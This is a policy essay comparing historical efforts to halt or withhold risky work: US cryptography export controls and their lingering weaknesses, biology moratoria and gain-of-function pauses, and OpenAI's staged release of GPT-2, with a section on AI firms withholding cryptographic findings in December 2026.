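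The 56-bit key was itself a compromise. It belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the NSA tried to persuade IBM, which designed the system, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false". That will not have helped the agency when it later asked companies and researchers to trust its judgement about how strong encryption could safely be.

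Daniel Bernstein, a former Berkeley graduate student, challenged the controls in court. He argued that publishing the source code for his encryption method online was speech and that the government could not make him get permission first. A federal district court agreed in 1996, and an appeals court panel did too in 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the new export rules allowed the government to argue that there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the controls were constitutional.

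Companies had complained for years that the export rules were handing business to foreign rivals. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by an expert panel at Congress's request, largely agreed and recommended making products with DES easy to export. Thirteen of the panel's 16 members had received security clearances, which made it harder for officials to say that critics would think differently if they knew the classified information.

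In 1999 a bill to loosen the export controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. The military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software instead of paying for its own, which was hard while the export rules discouraged companies from making that software secure.

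By changing the rules before Congress or the courts forced it to, the administration kept the power to write the next set, though Diffie and Landau call the change a capitulation. Widely sold "retail" products now needed only a one-time review, and anyone posting free source code online had only to notify the government. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for protecting national communication networks, the customers and products that mattered most to the NSA. Arguably the new limits were better than the original ones, although it took eight years and a great deal of pressure for the government to adopt them.

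### The weak versions outlived the rule

Companies had built the export limits into the software that secures the web. Browsers and servers supported several strengths of encryption and agreed on one at the start of each connection. To serve foreign customers legally, companies had to include an "export-grade" option, which limited some public keys to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because attackers can break them with methods far quicker than trying every possibility. By 1999, researchers with enough computers could break a 512-bit key.

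After 2000 nobody needed the export-grade option, but many servers kept it. In March 2015 Benjamin Beurdouche and colleagues disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a user and a website could request the website's export-grade key, and a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it even though they had requested a strong one. The attacker could then break the key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic.

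Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It exploited a flaw in the web's security protocol itself and used the export-grade version of the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack worked on 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered encryption.

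The limit was still endangering Americans and everyone else fifteen years after the government abandoned it. People usually cite irreversibility as an argument against publication, but it also applies to restrictions that change how other people build things.

### Lost intelligence or the wrong danger

The government had serious reasons for wanting limits, and Wallerstein lists three. Foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or use published research to attack American codes. The last risk worried the agency because it kept equipment for so long. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

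Even weak encryption could seriously hinder the NSA's interception of messages, because its equipment had a fraction of a second to determine whether a message was worth recording. Encryption marks messages as interesting when only a few people use it, but when many do, the equipment can't sort the messages and the agency runs out of storage. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept this argument and think the export policy prevented the widespread use of cryptography for 40 of its 50 years.

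It is very hard to estimate how much intelligence the country would have lost without the controls, partly because only the agencies know what they were reading, and they have good reason not to publish it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had taken up the academics' ideas much more slowly than he expected, and that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because "there was no demand". This may mean that the fear was exaggerated. Export controls may also have contributed to the slow uptake by discouraging companies from offering strong encryption, in which case it is partly evidence that the policy worked.

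The critics' main objection was that officials were guarding against the wrong danger. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer in 1977 that inadequate commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security, because businesses were coming to depend on computers. Inman later came to agree. He said that if he were making the decision again, he would want to know how quickly companies could put strong systems into use, and he cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm caused by weak security.

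I find the critics more persuasive on the 1990s than on the 1970s. By 1996 the harm from weak encryption was foreseeable, and a panel, most of whose members had seen classified evidence, had told the government so. In 1977 neither side could have known how much commerce would move onto computers. Hellman himself told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the argument he had stopped asking what was right and thought about how much impact he could have. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, commented that a researcher with a breakthrough is never a disinterested party.

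### December 2026

The latest case concerns ways of breaking cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged the operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

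Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards against their models helping people develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

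It is unclear who had the final say. The companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which could mean they asked for advice or needed permission. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

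No one has pointed to a rule about what to publish, either. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the companies' and the government's statements as coordinated. They quote Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saying that AI companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly, but they don't report any term that would settle what to publish. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

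Anthropic withheld an attack that affected cryptography in use, but it had earlier published attacks that did not yet threaten anyone, which suggests an unwritten rule. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in real use. On 16 November the company showed results about post-quantum cryptography to several outside cryptographers. Two weeks later it published them, and the cryptographers issued CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They judged the new attack far less practical than existing ones, which were already out of reach. Publishing attacks that do not yet threaten anyone and withholding those that do would be a sensible policy, and the company could easily write it down.

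Partial secrecy also has drawbacks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. The programmer Filippo Valsorda used the list to guess which widely used algorithm might be in trouble. His guess may be wrong, but a foreign intelligence service can read the same list. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems in the process. He also understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, so the people best placed to reassure others can't explain anything.

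The companies also gave up fairly little by withholding. They don't sell attacks on encryption, they rely on the same vulnerable systems as everybody else, and the need for secrecy should fade as people replace those systems. Neither company said it would stop developing the models that found the weaknesses, or that it would keep those models off the market. The episode therefore shows that AI developers will hold back a dangerous result when they lose little by it, but it doesn't show whether they would hold back a valuable model.

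### The four questions

Only the export limit was stated in advance. The NSA refused to tell Hellman what to avoid, the agency judged each paper as it arrived under the voluntary scheme, and the joint statement of December 2026 contains no threshold.

Exporters could easily tell when they had reached the limit, because they only had to count bits. Recognising a dangerous idea was much harder, even for the NSA, which had reviewed and approved the grant application that funded Rivest's work on RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the application was worded so generally that its staff "did not spot the threat". Anthropic and OpenAI did recognise the importance of what they had found, though attacks on working encryption are easier to recognise than most dangers.

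Large companies generally obeyed the export limit while it lasted, since they had a lot to lose. Individuals such as Zimmermann did not, and many academics ignored the rules when they put code online. The government changed the limit whenever it became too hard to maintain. Authors who took part in voluntary review cooperated, but the known cases never required much of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had not stated any promise, though they did hold back.

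The attempts to restrict research came too late, because the central ideas were already in print. Export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption for decades, but left ordinary users with weak protection. Nobody yet knows whether the companies acted in time in 2026. Two of them found weaknesses independently, so others may do the same. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption won't protect the messages they already have.

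The most capable models come from a few large companies that a government can identify and fine, as did the commercial software that the government managed to control in the 1990s. Once somebody publishes the weights, though, they are more like PGP, a working tool that anyone could copy and that the government failed to control. Pressure on companies worked for decades in cryptography, but it would therefore work for model weights only before release.

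## Did biologists stop when experiments looked dangerous?

Biologists have stopped experiments that looked dangerous at least four times since 1974. Researchers chose to stop the first two times, and the US government imposed the other two halts by withholding funding. These cases are closer to what AI developers promise than the cryptography cases are, because some of the people who stopped were giving up their own work.

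### The first moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and in 1971 he postponed the experiment.

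In April 1974 Berg brought seven scientists together at MIT to discuss the wider problem, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts. The meeting led to an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which *Science* published that July with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore and their co-signatories asked other researchers to defer two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards". One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

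The letter conceded that its concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who agreed to stop would know roughly when the pause would end.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine everybody observed the moratorium, which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science. Nobody had the power to punish a breach. Scientists probably complied partly because an academic would have gained little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. The signatories asking for restraint also included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had a good deal to lose by it because they had developed much of the technique.

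About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that some experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach for the laboratories it funded. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that covers all biohazards.

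### Papers that were already written

The next case was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Here, those properties could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more often. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

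According to the blog emptywheel, Fouchier's work showed that H5N1 could become more contagious without mixing with a more contagious virus. Kawaoka's team instead put the gene for an H5N1 surface protein into the 2009 swine flu virus, and one resulting strain infected ferrets by droplet but killed none.

NIH had funded the research, as its director noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). Serious debate about whether it was too dangerous began only after the teams had finished. They submitted their manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature* in October 2011, according to a press statement from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB (2012), which advises the US government. In December the board recommended withholding key details, fearing that somebody could use them to make and release a dangerous virus.

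In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work. The pause could stop follow-up experiments, but both teams already had their viruses.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, explains that the authors had supplied more data since December. The board still saw a potential for misuse, but said in a statement quoted by MDedge that "the additional information changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation".

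That may well have been a reasonable change of mind. But the board had no published standard for how much danger was too much, so outsiders couldn't check whether the new data had moved the papers across a threshold. A third of the members still voted against the Fouchier recommendation. The reversal was also easier to defend because, a day before the board announced it, the government had launched a policy on reviewing research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

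*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board's original advice had delayed both by about half a year. The researchers' own pause lasted longer, about a year instead of 60 days. When they ended it in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the United States issued new policies the following month.

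### Three viruses and a funding pause

On 17 October 2014, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gave a series of accidents in US government laboratories as the reason. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had risked exposure to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. Neither accident came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they had weakened confidence in containment generally, and the government responded by pausing the research whose pathogens it thought would do the most harm if they escaped.

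The pause covered experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. HHS said in its FAQ that work under contract had stopped, but that the pause was voluntary for researchers with existing grants. The White House also asked scientists to stop such experiments until a risk assessment was complete. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, this request left many of them unsure how to proceed.

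Agency heads could exempt a project if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to press reports from the end of the pause, 21 projects were halted and 10 were later exempted, so nearly half could restart while the pause was still in force. The pause had affected some research on treating MERS because it needed mice that could catch the disease, and adapting the virus to mice could count as making it more harmful to mammals.

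U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a case in which biologists did not stop. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, so its account needs some caution. In May 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit with an NIH grant, reported that its Chinese collaborators had built hybrid viruses resembling SARS, and proposed testing how well they infected cells and animals. NIH staff referred the proposal to an internal committee, which let it proceed. The committee's review began after the first hybrids had been built.

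BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the government expected to finish its review in 2015. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a procedure under which agencies would refer proposals to HHS if the research might create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By early 2023, HHS had reviewed only three or four projects.

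That number may be low because very few researchers wanted to do such work, because the trigger was too narrow, or because agencies were reluctant to refer projects they wanted to fund. There is some evidence that the trigger was too narrow. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the biosecurity board had proposed extending reviews to pathogens without a high fatality rate. Covid, for example, kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so easily that it caused a global disaster.

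### Horsepox

In January 2018 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, with a colleague from the drug company Tonix, published a paper describing how they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus that appeared to have died out in nature. They had ordered pieces of its DNA by mail and assembled them for about $100,000. Tonix wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to threaten people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox in a similar way.

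The work fell outside nearly all of the American rules. The funding pause covered only three kinds of virus, and a company was paying for this research in Canada. Since 2012, US policy had listed the revival of extinct agents as a concern, but only for 15 named agents, and horsepox was not one of them. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the virus in late 2016, more than a year before the paper appeared, but by then only publication of the method could still be stopped.

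Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that research on extinct pathogens would draw the highest level of scrutiny under the May 2024 US policy. But the policy was tied to federal funding, so a privately funded foreign laboratory could still have rebuilt horsepox without violating it.

A check on the sale of DNA might work better, because the supplier could notice a suspicious order before the virus exists. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, notes that by July 2027 federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy. Private buyers will have more freedom, but the rule gives at least part of the decision about whether an experiment goes ahead to a supplier who isn't hoping to publish the result.

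### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy required special review for more experiments than the old one, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than one proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the new policy an A minus. He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

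The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and for a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. That June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspend it everywhere else, and accept no requests for exceptions. Researchers had 12 days to check their own projects and report anything NIH had missed.

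NIH suspended about 40 projects. In *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025), Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infection, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so it is an unlikely candidate for the next pandemic. The group found that 12 of the suspended projects came under a clause about making an organism resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies were using standard methods to find out how the bacteria resist drugs, persist despite treatment or evade the immune system.

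NIH's specialists had tried to limit the pause to fewer projects. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces an NIH statement that staff had identified projects that might fall under the definition, then "inappropriately" assessed which ones did and shortened the list. The agency's principal deputy director told them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that he had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers considered safe. These accounts differ mainly in whether they present the change as correcting the staff or overruling them. Either way, the scope of the pause depended heavily on who applied the definition.

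The permanent policy arrived on 20 July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) comes closer to a complete stopping rule than anything the AI companies had promised in public statements:

- **Trigger:** an experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, and that could have significant negative consequences for society.
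- **Measurement:** researchers and their institutions assess each project, and a new review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.
- **Decider:** the funding agency, on the recommendation of that body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest.
- **Action:** a ban on federal money, plus an immediate halt and a report within 24 hours if an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition.
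- **Consequence:** possible loss of current federal funding and up to five years without new money for life sciences.

The policy's form is good, but its trigger is much less precise than it looks. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the possible ways to apply it range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research generally. The document also gives agencies inconsistent deadlines for issuing guidance, with 180 days in one place and 120 in another.

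In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that the projects flagged in 2025 would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. A Harvard Medical School list that includes NIH notices up to 16 November, a day before the shorter deadline, still told researchers to watch for that guidance. By then, some scientists had been waiting about 17 months.

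### Why the pauses ran over

AI developers who promise to stop seem likely to restart too early. The biological pauses mostly had the opposite problem.

| Pause | Who called it | What set it off | Exceptions | Expected end | Actual end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists | Fear of hazardous new organisms | Most other DNA work continued | Meeting in early 1975 | February 1975, with formal guidelines in 1976 |
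| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Alarm over two finished studies | Other flu research continued | 60 days | January 2013 |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | White House and HHS | Laboratory accidents | Urgent health or security needs | 2015 | December 2017 |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function, 2025 | President Trump | Long-running fears, which Covid intensified | None at NIH | Later in 2025 | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

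In the last three cases the pause depended on governments finishing new rules, which took far longer than announced. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate that "policy processes seldom move as quickly as advances in science and technology" and argued for flexible oversight (Wolinetz 2024). Officials did not lose grants or students while they wrote the rules, so they had less reason to hurry than the scientists did. By contrast, Asilomar's organisers were scientists who wanted to get back to work, and they had a date for the meeting.

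A pause would hurt an AI company that enforces its own stopping rule, so the company would be tempted to end the pause early. A rule could deal with both problems by setting a review date and giving the decision to someone outside the company.

### Did review come too late?

Defenders of the biologists' record can say that the pauses produced rules. Asilomar led to the NIH guidelines, the H5N1 argument to new federal policies, and the funding pause to the 2017 review procedure. They also think the research saves lives. Even when announcing the funding pause, the U.S. government (2014) wrote that gain-of-function studies help scientists judge which agents could cause a pandemic, inform public health planning and help develop countermeasures.

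If scientists know which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals, surveillance teams can look for them in poultry. How much this helps depends on whether laboratories test enough birds in time and whether the same mutations have the same effect in another strain. Vaccine researchers have a stronger case when they need an altered virus to test a treatment, as in the MERS projects. Neither benefit shows whether a particular experiment was worth its risk, or whether a safer one could have answered the same question.

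Critics such as Lipsitch object that officials reviewed the dangerous work after scientists had done it, and the critics are right about the bird flu papers. NIH funded the research and could have examined the plans years earlier, yet the biosecurity board was arguing about manuscripts. The horsepox paper and the SARS-like hybrids followed the same pattern. The main counterexample is the 1974 moratorium, when Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to hold off on experiments before knowing whether they were dangerous.

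Earlier review is difficult, however. Gronvall points out in the Chinese translation of *Science*'s report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. A rule triggered by a dangerous result takes effect only after the organism exists, but a rule covering every experiment that could conceivably have such a result will stop a lot of harmless work, as the tuberculosis suspensions show. The same article reports that NIH had also halted antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly.

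The 2026 policy tries to handle this by requiring review of plausible risks beforehand and an immediate halt after a surprise. The combination is sensible if the reviewers know the field well enough to tell the two groups of experiments apart, but the American Society for Microbiology fears that they will flag too many experiments. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" on illness.

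On balance, the critics have the stronger argument about timing, but the defenders have a good case against broad bans. These positions are compatible, because a government could review a small number of clearly described experiments before funding them and leave most tuberculosis research alone. Lipsitch, after all, preferred the 2024 policy to its successor. AI developers face a similar timing problem when they test a model for biological risk after they have already built it.

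### Stopping the work or stopping the paper

The 1974 letter specified in advance which experiments to postpone, clearly enough that another biologist could tell whether a given experiment was included. Before the H5N1 papers, there was no comparable threshold for doing the experiments or publishing them. The 2014 and 2025 pauses set conditions for later work, but the 2025 pause was vague, so researchers had difficulty telling whether it applied to them.

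People recognised the danger of the recombinant DNA experiments early because the scientists planning them talked to microbiologists. The potential harm from the H5N1 experiments became a public issue when the results were ready to publish. The horsepox team crossed no threshold that applied to it, and a government that looked only at research it funded was unlikely to notice the work.

Researchers have a good record of honouring pauses on experiments. The National Library of Medicine describes full compliance in 1974, and the flu researchers waited far longer than they had promised. Later pauses relied on control of funding, which constrains university laboratories much more than companies with their own money. There is much less evidence of restraint in publication. The one serious attempt to withhold details, in December 2011, ended in full publication within months, although the board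 changed its advice openly and no author defied it. The 2026 policy bans funding for experiments but only suggests that journals "consider" extra review of papers on potentially dangerous work.

Stopping the experiment was also the only way to prevent the new organism from existing. The 1974 pause came early enough to do this, as did the funding pauses for at least some projects. Withholding the H5N1 details could have slowed other people down, but it could not have protected anyone from an accident in the two laboratories that already had the viruses. A promise to keep model weights private has the same limit, because the developer still has the model and someone might steal it.

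## Did staged release include a point at which it would stop?

Staged release means publishing a system in steps, by size or by audience, with time between steps to look for harm. The biosecurity board had to decide about finished papers, but a developer with several versions of a model can publish a weak one, watch what people do with it and then decide about the next. Each gap is an obvious place to stop, but whether the developer would ever have to stop depends on which results it said beforehand would make it do so.

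OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged release of a language model in 2019. Its text generator, GPT-2, had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write a convincing page about Brexit or Miley Cyrus roughly half the time, but it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February 2019 it published the smallest and withheld the other three. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

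In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, and it had not yet mentioned stages. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revision of its stance. The last stage came on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

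| Parameters | Share of full size | Weights published | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 8% | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | 23% | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 50% | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 100% | November 2019 | 6.91 |

In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before publishing the second size. The list included how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, any signs of misuse, and the demand for good uses. The list is sensible, but OpenAI gave no number for any item and did not explain how it would weigh the items.

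### What OpenAI looked for between stages

OpenAI gave the unreleased versions of GPT-2 to outside partners, including a team at Cornell University that tested whether readers believed the text. In one group, 72 per cent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The test somewhat overstated the model's ability, because a person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In August, OpenAI released a model twice the size of the last one and wrote in the announcement that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

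The Cornell team also asked people to score text from each model size, and the table shows the results. In November OpenAI said the scores made it more inclined to publish the full model, because that model scored 6.91, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest.

That reasoning compares each version with the one before, which is already public, so it can't reveal that the previous version was too convincing. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, but only 0.19 of that came in the last step. A developer can make every step look small by splitting a release into enough of them. Comparing each version with a fixed score, chosen before the survey, would have avoided this.

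OpenAI came closest to naming a standard when it discussed detection. In August it estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to work, because it would have to check so many posts. If a detector is 95 per cent accurate on both human and machine text, and a website runs it on a million human-written posts, it will wrongly flag 50,000 of them. At 99.99 per cent it will wrongly flag 100. By November OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which it conceded was not good enough to use alone. OpenAI published the model anyway, arguing that access to the weights would help other people build better detectors.

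After nine months, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign of anyone doing it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It had also been watching people use the weaker versions, which gives limited evidence of how people would misuse the strongest.

### A schedule without a trigger

In August OpenAI said that two things could stop the sequence. It planned to publish the full model in a few months, but thought it "plausible that findings from a partner, or malicious usage" of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan.

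Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, then showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The researchers did this themselves for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI reported the finding in the post announcing the full model's release. It may have been right to go ahead, since the finding was unsurprising and the smaller versions were already public. But OpenAI had never said what sort of finding would lead it to stop the release.

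The stages therefore set the pace of full publication but included no result that would have stopped it. Publication was the default, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have had to persuade OpenAI that the evidence was bad enough. A trigger would have been hard to write in February, because nobody had measured much, but easy by August. OpenAI could have said that it would keep the full model private for another year if readers scored it above 7, or if no detector reached 99 per cent. Those numbers are arbitrary, and the first would have let the release go ahead, but either would have made the decision depend partly on the last survey or the last detector.

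By November the purpose of the staged release had also changed. Other groups had published larger models since August, so holding back GPT-2 no longer achieved much. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Because the test was of finishing the process, it didn't show what a developer would do if the results between stages were bad.

### Two students and $50,000

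People could estimate from the start how long withholding GPT-2 would work. In the week of the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of a copy in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so training it should take a month on 80. Amazon rented servers with eight processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000, perhaps double that after trial and error. Howard guessed that a copy would take at least a couple of months.

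In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and shortly after it published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected their own web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted up. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most standard tests.

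The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They also thought models like GPT-2 were the best tools for catching machine-written text, so keeping them private mainly held back people trying to detect it. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details but hadn't succeeded.

Their release took away most of whatever choice OpenAI had left. If a partner had reported something alarming in September, OpenAI could have kept its own file private, but anybody could already download an equivalent. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. All of them had held back from publishing a full-sized version for a while, but a single release made that restraint nearly pointless.

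Another student, Connor Leahy, had trained his own version and decided not to publish it, though nothing obliged him to hold it back. He wrote in *Addendum* that it was not identical to OpenAI's, because he lacked the details, and that he had made "several rookie mistakes" in evaluating it.

### Needless alarm or useful practice?

Many language researchers thought the episode was a publicity stunt. The Next Web complained that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, which led to a burst of same-day stories about an AI too dangerous to release. It suggested a more accurate headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

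Howard had more sympathy for OpenAI, even though he was setting out the case for release. He agreed that GPT-2 contained no great technical advance, but ordinary people who saw its output were amazed, and showing that something is possible is often the hardest part of inventing it. He thought a few months' warning would let people prepare, as software companies do when researchers tell them privately about a security flaw. But the groups he feared most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, could easily afford $100,000, so withholding the model would mostly exclude small organisations. He did not know which consideration should carry more weight.

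OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was practice. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

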